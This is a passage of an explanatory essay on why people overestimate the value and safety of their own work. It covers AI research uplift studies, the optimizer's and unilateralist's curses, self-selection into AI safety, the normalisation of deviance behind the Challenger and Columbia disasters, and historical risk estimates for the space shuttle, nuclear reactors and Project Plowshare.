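At the time of the survey, METR's own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had both asked people about their gains from AI and measured those gains in the same people, so it is unclear how far people's beliefs about current tools differ from the truth. The tools have improved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to one of two Anthropic models and spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not measure the speed-up over working without AI.

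METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

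Someone can also be right about how much faster they work and still overestimate the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. When firms used AI agents, the extra code piled up waiting for colleagues to review it.

A formula that METR published in July 2026 estimates how much a researcher's output rises when AI speeds up coding. It divides the researcher's work into coding and everything else, and the result depends on how easily more of one can replace the other. Suppose coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, and AI makes it ten times faster. If the research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, output rises only 1.8 times, because the other half takes as long as before. If extra code can readily replace other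 work, output can rise more than five times. A researcher who notices only the faster coding could easily report a gain of close to ten times.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder estimates the value of ten safety projects, all of which are worth nothing. The errors in the estimates are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 unit of the truth. If the funder picks the project with the highest estimate, that project will appear to be worth about 1.54 on average. This overestimate occurs without anyone exaggerating, because picking the highest estimate also picks the most favourable error.

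Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, the best of three worthless options appears to be worth 0.85. The effect grows with the number of options. The best of a hundred worthless projects would appear to be worth about 2.5, so a funder who searches more widely should expect a larger disappointment.

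Real projects differ in value, which weakens the curse. In a 2007 correction to some of their numbers, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more. A project that is much better than the others will usually be chosen on merit. But some overestimation remains as long as errors affect the choice, even in a careful experiment. For example, the gym programme with the largest measured effect of the 53 probably had a smaller true effect.

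The calculation for the ten projects also assumes that the errors are independent. If the projects share most of their errors, picking the highest estimate adds less overestimation. For instance, if three-quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all ten, the project with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.77 on average instead of 1.54. The shared error might come from a wrong assumption about how AI will develop, which raises or lowers every estimate together. This error can be larger than the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't come from choosing among the projects.

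Finally, the curse arises only when someone chooses between options, so it doesn't apply to a researcher who has only ever considered one project. Most researchers, though, discard several ideas before they settle on one.

### Shrinking an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is already known about projects of the same kind. They call this "disciplined skepticism". When both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the formula is:

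adjusted estimate = m + w × (x − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here x is the original estimate, m is the prior mean (the average true value of similar projects), s is the standard deviation of those true values, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimate. The weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences between projects and close to 0 when they are much larger.

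Suppose similar projects have been worth 2 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A team estimates that its new project is worth 8, and such estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The weight is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2. If more precise measurement reduced the standard deviation of the errors to 0.5, the weight would be 0.8 and the adjusted estimate 6.8. In the example of ten worthless projects, s is zero because the projects all have the same true value. The weight is therefore also zero, and the apparent value of 1.54 shrinks to zero.

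The adjustment can also change which project a funder should choose. Suppose similar projects have an average value of 2 units, with a standard deviation of 2. An ambitious project has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 3, and a modest one has an estimated value of 7 with a standard error of 1. After shrinking, the estimate for the ambitious project falls to about 4.5 and the estimate for the modest one falls to 6. If the two estimates had been equally uncertain, shrinking would have reduced both but kept their order.

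Using the formula requires knowing m, s and e. An official planning a new reminder letter could start from the nudge units' average of 1.4 points, but a funder of AI safety research has no such record. A hierarchical model can help by estimating m and s from the whole pool of options. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, and that he and others did the same in an article published a year after theirs. But if every estimate in the pool is 3 units too high, the estimate of m will also be 3 units too high, and the model can't detect the error.

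The value of research projects may also not follow a normal distribution. If a few projects are worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one, a very high estimate is more likely to be accurate than the formula implies, and shrinking it would hide some of the best opportunities. This is partly why people in AI safety disagree about how far to discount their own estimates.

### The unilateralist's curse

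Selection can happen among people as well as projects. In an auction, for example, the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply similar reasoning to people who all want to serve the common good and who can each take a step that affects everybody. If each relies only on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because only one person needs to overestimate its value.

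Suppose five teams separately discover a training method that makes AI models easier to monitor but also more powerful. Publishing it would have a net value of −1, because the harm from faster capabilities progress would outweigh the benefit of better monitoring. Each team estimates this value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Any one team has about a 16% chance of publishing, but the chance that at least one of the five publishes is about 58%. With ten teams, it would be 82%.

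In this example, a team that publishes estimates the value of publishing at about +0.5, on average. It has no bias in favour of its own work, and it would probably have been right to trust the same estimation method for a decision that affected only itself. If the five teams had voted and published only with a majority in favour, the chance of publication would have been about 3%.

By the same arithmetic, letting any one team block a step leads to too much caution. If publishing would do good, with a value of +1, and any of the five teams could veto it, the most pessimistic team would decide for everyone and would block it 58% of the time.

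The example assumes that the teams are equally well informed, don't talk to one another and can't undo the step. If a team learns that four others found the method months ago and chose not to publish, it has a reason to lower its own estimate, but often it won't know that the others exist. If one team has better information than the rest, following the majority may be a mistake.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recommends that people in this position give more weight to what the others think. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a serious objection to the principle as a general rule, since people who acted against the prevailing view have sometimes done a lot of good, but it doesn't affect the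 calculation for cases that meet the assumptions. It is an open question how many decisions in AI safety meet them.

### Self-selection into a field

People tend to join a field because they think highly of it. Suppose 1,000 people consider working on AI safety, and each estimates how much good the field does. Their errors are independent and average zero, so the group's average estimate is right. If the 100 with the highest estimates join, they will overestimate the field's value by an average of about 1.75 standard deviations. The 900 who stay out will underestimate it by an average of only about 0.2, because there are nine times as many of them.

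This makes agreement among colleagues less informative than it seems. A new researcher with doubts might ask ten people in the office whether the work is worthwhile and hear ten sincere, well-argued explanations of why it is, because most of the people who would have said no took other jobs. In this example the outsiders' average is closer to the truth, but in practice outsiders have usually spent less time on the question, so their errors may be larger.

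The example makes two assumptions that are too strong, that people choose a field by how much good they think it does and that their estimates differ only because of errors. Some people join for the salary, because a friend works there or because the problems are interesting, which weakens the link between joining and overestimating. People's estimates of the good they could personally do may also differ for sound reasons, since a skilled programmer may contribute more than somebody without technical training. If such real differences account for half of the variance in estimates, the average overestimate falls from about 1.75 to 0.9 standard deviations.

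People sorted themselves by expected benefit in METR's second trial, since those who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. The trial concerned programming tasks, not careers, so it can't show how strong the effect is in AI safety. Experience could correct the overestimate if people learned after joining how much good their work did. But people who become disillusioned are more likely to leave, which raises the average opinion of the work among those who remain, even if none of them has changed their mind.

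## How organisations come to accept warning signs

A researcher can overrate a project for years if nobody measures what it achieves. NASA had much better feedback on its space shuttle. After almost every launch it recovered the two booster rockets from the sea, and engineers took them apart to look for damage. They often found and reported damage but kept recommending flights. On 28 January 1986 a booster joint failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing all seven people on board. Vaughan's theory is meant to explain how competent people could do this.

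### The damaged seals

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built each booster in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from both. According to the official investigation, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage to them.

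A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing, so it squeezed the rings less tightly. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol didn't think the movement would cause significant problems. The rings and the metal shims around the joint became thicker, but nobody redesigned the joint. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring about 0.28 inches thick. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the third flight.

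Vaughan found that NASA's handling of O-ring erosion repeatedly went through the same five steps. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged the risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. For example, after a flight in February 1984, engineers found two eroded rings, and Thiokol and Marshall opened formal problem reports. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. On 30 March the top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The shuttle flew a week later and came back with more erosion.

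The margin between those two figures was only about 5%. More importantly, engineers now compared new damage with a limit of 0.090 inches instead of the original limit of zero.

The backup ring had a similar history. In December 1982 Marshall formally recognised that it might not seal once the joint had opened, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

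In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Hot gas got past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". After a flight that April, engineers found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

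Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joint to check for leaks, and Mulloy thought the pressure had been too low to reveal the bad ring behind the putty. Higher pressure would catch such faults, but it also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. The Rogers Commission found damage in only one of the joints between segments during the first nine flights. After the test pressure in those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the flights had damage there.

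### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers had tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the rings had flown.

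Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, admitted he couldn't quantify his concern. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

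Thiokol's team asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, using photographs and a sketch of the joint. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation not to launch.

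Lund later told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Normally the contractor had to prove that the boosters were ready. There was too little evidence about cold launches for either side to prove its case, so the outcome depended largely on which side had the burden of proof.

### What the temperature data showed

The managers on the call looked for a link between temperature and damage, but they compared only the flights with damage. Those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. Almost all the flights they left out had been warm.

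With every flight included, the joints between segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data.

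Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) avoided the problem in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* by fitting a smooth curve to the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. Their estimate of the chance that any one of the six primary rings between segments would suffer damage was:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5.085 + 0.1156 × t))

where t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The formula gives about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch. On that estimate, about five of the six rings would suffer some damage. Most damaged rings still sealed, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure. It was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

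The exact figures are uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, and Dalal and colleagues knew the outcome of the flight. But the link with temperature was in the data NASA and Thiokol had that night.

### Reading safety from success

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights was much weaker than it sounded. If each flight has a chance p of ending in disaster, the chance that 24 in a row succeed is (1 − p)^24. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.117, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 24 flights without a loss rule out only failure rates above about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight. A shuttle that failed once in 25 flights on average would have had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

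Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100 would take about 300 flights without a loss. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two.

The calculation also treats all flights as alike. None of the 24 had launched at a temperature near 31°F, so their success was even weaker evidence about that morning's launch.

Counting only disasters also ignores the evidence from damaged rings. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst loss in a joint between segments had been 0.053 inches, which he considered a safety factor of about two and a half. Feynman rejected this kind of reasoning in his appendix. If engineers design a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has already failed. The bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

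### Vaughan's three causes

In a chapter of a spaceflight history (NASA, 2006), Vaughan attributes the drift to the culture of the engineers' work group, production pressure and what she calls structural secrecy.

The people who worked on the boosters shared a belief, built up from their own experience, that the damage was tolerable. Every shuttle mission had unexpected problems, so a problem wasn't alarming in itself. A flight with erosion was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The worst cases seemed to come from freak circumstances, such as the record cold of January 1985. Once erosion became frequent, it looked normal for the machine.

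Production pressure made this belief harder to question. NASA was always short of money, and its funding from Congress depended partly on keeping to the launch schedule. Managers halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but they were unwilling to halt them to fully investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following the required procedures also reassured people that they had done everything they could.

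Structural secrecy means that the way an organisation divides up its work keeps people from understanding a danger, even if nobody is hiding it. Senior NASA officials relied on the project engineers for both the data and its interpretation. At the top-level review after the January 1985 flight, the O-rings were mentioned only once, and the damage was described as "acceptable". The officials above Mulloy who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about his launch constraint or the six waivers. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the conference call.

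### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

A harsher reading is that the managers knew the danger and took a chance. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Scholars call the strongest version of this view the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a safety rule whenever they expect to gain more than they lose.

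Vaughan disagrees, writing, "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). In her account, engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced both managers and engineers that it was safe to fly. Boisjoly's testimony supports this, since he said test results had made him comfortable with flying at normal temperatures. A manager who expected a disaster would also have had little to gain from launching, because losing a shuttle would delay the programme far longer than waiting for warmer weather.

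But some of the people involved were badly worried by the summer of 1985. In July Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a joint failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, opened a report on the team working on the seals with the word "HELP!" That December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer Brian Russell told the commission that he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it."

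Vaughan's theory therefore explains the years up to early 1985 better than the months that followed. By then several engineers no longer regarded the damage as normal, but they struggled to get anyone to act. But this isn't evidence of a deliberate gamble. Lund, for example, said he realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

### What recurred in the Columbia accident

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, although the design requirements didn't allow it. NASA had treated the resulting damage as a maintenance problem since the first shuttle flight.

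The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA hadn't fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. One of the failings it listed was "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". After foam struck the shuttle's wing, engineers asked for satellite images of it, but managers blocked the request because it hadn't gone through the proper channels. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that there was a danger.

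NASA made many changes after Challenger, but its safety system was still weak. The Rogers Commission called for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety teams still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again, and each successful mission made these cuts easier to justify.

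Before Challenger, engineers wrote a long series of worried memos about the seals, but Vaughan found no comparable record of concern about foam before Columbia. An organisation can evidently normalise a danger without overruling any dissenters, which makes the process harder to detect.

Vaughan worked on the board's staff and wrote most of the chapter comparing the accidents, so the board's agreement with her isn't independent confirmation of her theory. But the evidence of repeated foam loss and weak safety offices doesn't depend on her interpretation. When NASA responded to the board's criticism of its deadline-driven culture, it set another tight deadline. On 16 December 2003 it invited outside experts to propose a three-year programme of cultural change and gave them until 6 January to reply. It later extended the deadline by ten days.

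### Evidence from other industries

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) examined 33 studies from high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, rail and aviation, and identified seven recurring elements. Two are that people become used to a risk and that nothing bad happens when they depart from a rule. Four others encourage further departures: production pressure, leadership, workplace culture and badly designed procedures. The seventh is how well the organisation responds to early warnings.

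Train drivers who were running late, for example, gradually changed how they interpreted warning signals so that they could keep moving faster. On some routes they saw cautionary signals for the whole journey, and the signals lost much of their effect. Hospital staff can become used to alarms in the same way. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* retells a case in which an anaesthetist switched off a patient's ventilator for an X-ray and didn't switch it back on. Staff had set the alarms to stay silent indefinitely, so nothing alerted the team, and the patient died.

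Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three of those papers discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine from the energy and process industries. Doctors and nurses also often broke rules to help a patient, for example by skipping a step that caused discomfort.

Sedlar and colleagues' review shows that people in many industries find the theory useful, but it doesn't establish how common the process is or how much it increases the risk of an accident. They searched for papers that already used the term "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, so they were bound to find researchers who thought the idea applied. Thirteen of the 33 papers were conceptual articles, and many others were case studies of accidents. Barkett and colleagues therefore overstate the findings when they cite the review as consistent evidence of the same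 dynamics in every sector it covered.

### Normal accidents and drift into failure

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that accidents are unavoidable however careful the operators are, because small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody can foresee or stop. Challenger doesn't fit this description well, since engineers had known for years which part might fail and what would happen if it did. Vaughan accepts that nobody can prevent every accident, but she thinks both shuttle disasters were preventable because their warning signs had accumulated for so long.

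Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* is closer to Vaughan's account. Dekker describes organisations that adapt to competition and scarce resources through many small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify. His theory is broader because the drift doesn't have to involve a written standard or a formal decision to accept a risk. It therefore applies to more organisations, but it is also harder to say when drift has occurred.

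### The problem of hindsight

Researchers usually apply Vaughan's theory after a disaster, when they already know which departures from the rules turned out to matter. They rarely study the departures that did no harm. Suppose 800 of 1,000 chemical plants have relaxed a safety rule, and eight of them have an accident. Two of the 200 plants that kept the rule also have one. An investigator who studies only the accidents will find a relaxed rule in 80% of them, even though the risk was 1% in both kinds of plant.

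Vaughan tried to limit hindsight bias by using engineers' memos and review documents from before the accident to reconstruct what people knew and believed at the time of each decision. This makes it less likely that she misjudged what they were thinking, but it can't show how many similar histories ended without an accident.

Robin Dillon and colleagues (2013), whose work Sedlar and colleagues describe, looked for drift before the two space shuttle disasters by counting the problems that NASA staff reported on each mission. Reports declined in the years before both accidents, and Dillon and colleagues thought staff had probably stopped regarding some problems as worth reporting. But reports would also decline if engineers were successfully fixing problems, so the count needs checking against what was happening to the hardware.

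After Columbia, NASA set up a safety centre that could do some of this checking. Its tasks included reviewing recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. Such a review includes departures that never caused an accident, which studies of disasters leave out.

Some organisations also use the theory as a warning before anything has gone wrong. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat* lists normalisation of deviance among four threats that companies should look for in their own operations. This is a sensible precaution if looking takes little effort, but it doesn't show that companies can reliably tell harmful drift from harmless change.

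### When relaxing a rule is sound learning

Organisations often write their first safety rules with little experience, and some of those rules are too strict. After long periods without accidents, people notice the rules' drawbacks more. A hospital can treat more patients if it drops a useless check, and a company that never relaxed a rule would be ignoring evidence.

Barkett and colleagues suggest using timing to tell sound learning from normalisation. Changes that reflect sound learning should follow new safety information, while normalisation should follow competitive pressure. This helps only partly, because new information and commercial pressure can arrive at the same time.

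The O-rings show how hard the distinction can be to make. NASA and Thiokol weren't relying on luck alone, because their tests showed that a badly eroded ring could still seal, but the tests didn't show how the joint would behave in the cold. In April 1985, erosion of one ring reached almost twice the calculated maximum, so the prediction behind the relaxed limit had failed, at least for that type of joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the other joints.

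Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the seals that August. In a single list of recommendations, they said it was safe to continue flying and asked for more hot and cold tests to establish the safety margins for eroded rings.

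## How other risky fields judged their own work

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about how often a shuttle would fail, and the shuttle eventually flew often enough to show whose estimate was closer. Nuclear engineers, weapons scientists, virologists and aircraft makers have also estimated the benefits and dangers of their own work. For each field, we can ask who made the estimates, how accurate they were and who corrected them.

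### The space shuttle

When Feynman investigated the Challenger accident, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the average risk per flight runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is inside that range, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is far outside it. The chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

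The managers could have started from the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature solid-fuel rocket, once the early faults of new designs were left out. With great care, he thought, slightly better than 1 in 100 might be possible. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

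Engineers didn't all agree either. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, put the chance that the engines would make a mission fail at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's managers again claimed 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle to a main engine failure. If the risk of such a loss had been 2 in 100 per flight, the chance of that record would have been only about 7%. The top of the consultant's range was therefore probably too pessimistic, at least for the engines as NASA later improved them, but 135 flights are too few to show which of the other estimates was closest.

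An estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many of the shuttle engines' blades, but counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but the evidence that they did came from three engines that had run for a long time with cracked blades.

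Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The method of risk assessment can also produce optimism. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. Analysts typically model a mature vehicle, as if its builders had already found and fixed the early faults.

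NASA later reassessed the shuttle's risk in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, using 30 years of flight experience. A news report reposted on collectSPACE says that by the end the shuttle was ten times safer than on its first flight. John Shannon, the programme's manager, said there had been "no way to know" the real risk at the time. That is too generous to the managers of 1986, because their own engineers had estimated the risk at 1 in 100, which was a thousand times higher than the managers' figure and much closer to the real one. But if the early flights were much riskier than the average, even the engineers' estimate was probably too optimistic for those flights.

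### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers couldn't count past disasters as Ullian had, because no large commercial reactor in the United States had melted down. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to direct a study of the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975 and published the result. Some AEC officials wanted to use the study to prove that reactors were safe, Thomas Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the project. Before the study began, Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, doubted that anyone knew how to do one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

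About 60 people worked on it over three years, mostly at AEC headquarters. They took an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an "event tree" of what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. For each system they also drew a "fault tree", which traces a failure back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gave the chance of that accident.

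Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, such as a fire that cuts the power to both, both will fail about once in 900 attempts.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, accurate to within a factor of 5 either way. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, a person living near one would have a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and that a reactor accident was about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. The NRC's chairman called the report "a soundly based and impressive work".

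Critics disagreed, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and found the study honest, but concluded that it had "greatly understated" its margins of error. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had probably lowered it by handling shared causes of failure badly, but had also raised it by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study was so hard to follow that reviewers struggled to check it. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

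The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, thought the study had if anything overstated the danger. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the results were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 at worst, and were most likely quite pessimistic. The industry stood to benefit from that conclusion, though one of EPRI's staff had served on Lewis's panel.

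On 18 January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it didn't regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that a valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control room's instruments showed it as closed. The operators didn't realise they were losing water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

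The accident suggests that Rasmussen's figure was too low but doesn't prove it. American reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years by then. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2% at Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 per year, and about 10% at 1 in 4,000, the top of the stated margin. American reactors have since run for several thousand more reactor-years without another core melt, although the NRC tightened its rules after the accident.

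Some of the study's other conclusions held up well. It had predicted that a core melt would most likely kill nobody. At Three Mile Island the average dose to the 2 million people nearby was about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and researchers found no detectable effects on health. The study had also identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of core melts. The NRC had publicised the study's reassuring total, but, as Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978, its research and regulation didn't adequately reflect those findings about causes.

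The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that after years without evidence of harm to the public, the belief that reactors were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Engineers had studied huge pipe breaks in detail and neglected smaller failures, in which more depended on the operators. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, had noticed that operators wrongly turned off the emergency cooling in an earlier accident. He warned 13 months before Three Mile Island that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident, but no new instructions reached the operators. The commission also quoted a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

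Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take a more favourable view of the nuclear field, crediting it with setting limits on risk through public debate. They cite the engineer Chauncey Starr's principle that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Rasmussen's team formally followed this principle by stating that it had made no judgement about what risk was acceptable. But measuring and persuading were not clearly separate in practice, and Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe.

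### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The AEC also promoted nuclear explosions for civil engineering through Project Plowshare. Its strongest advocates were scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons. They proposed using explosions to dig harbours and canals, release natural gas and extract oil from shale. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) recounts that the laboratory's director, the physicist Edward Teller, told Alaskans in 1959, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card."

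The programme carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, planners were generally confident that the projects would be safe by the standards of the time, but less confident that they would be cheaper than ordinary methods. Some of the safety predictions were wrong. The designers of the first test, Gnome, expected it to contain its radiation, but a radioactive cloud escaped within minutes. A 1965 test, Palanquin, produced more radiation than predicted, and its debris nearly drifted into Canada.

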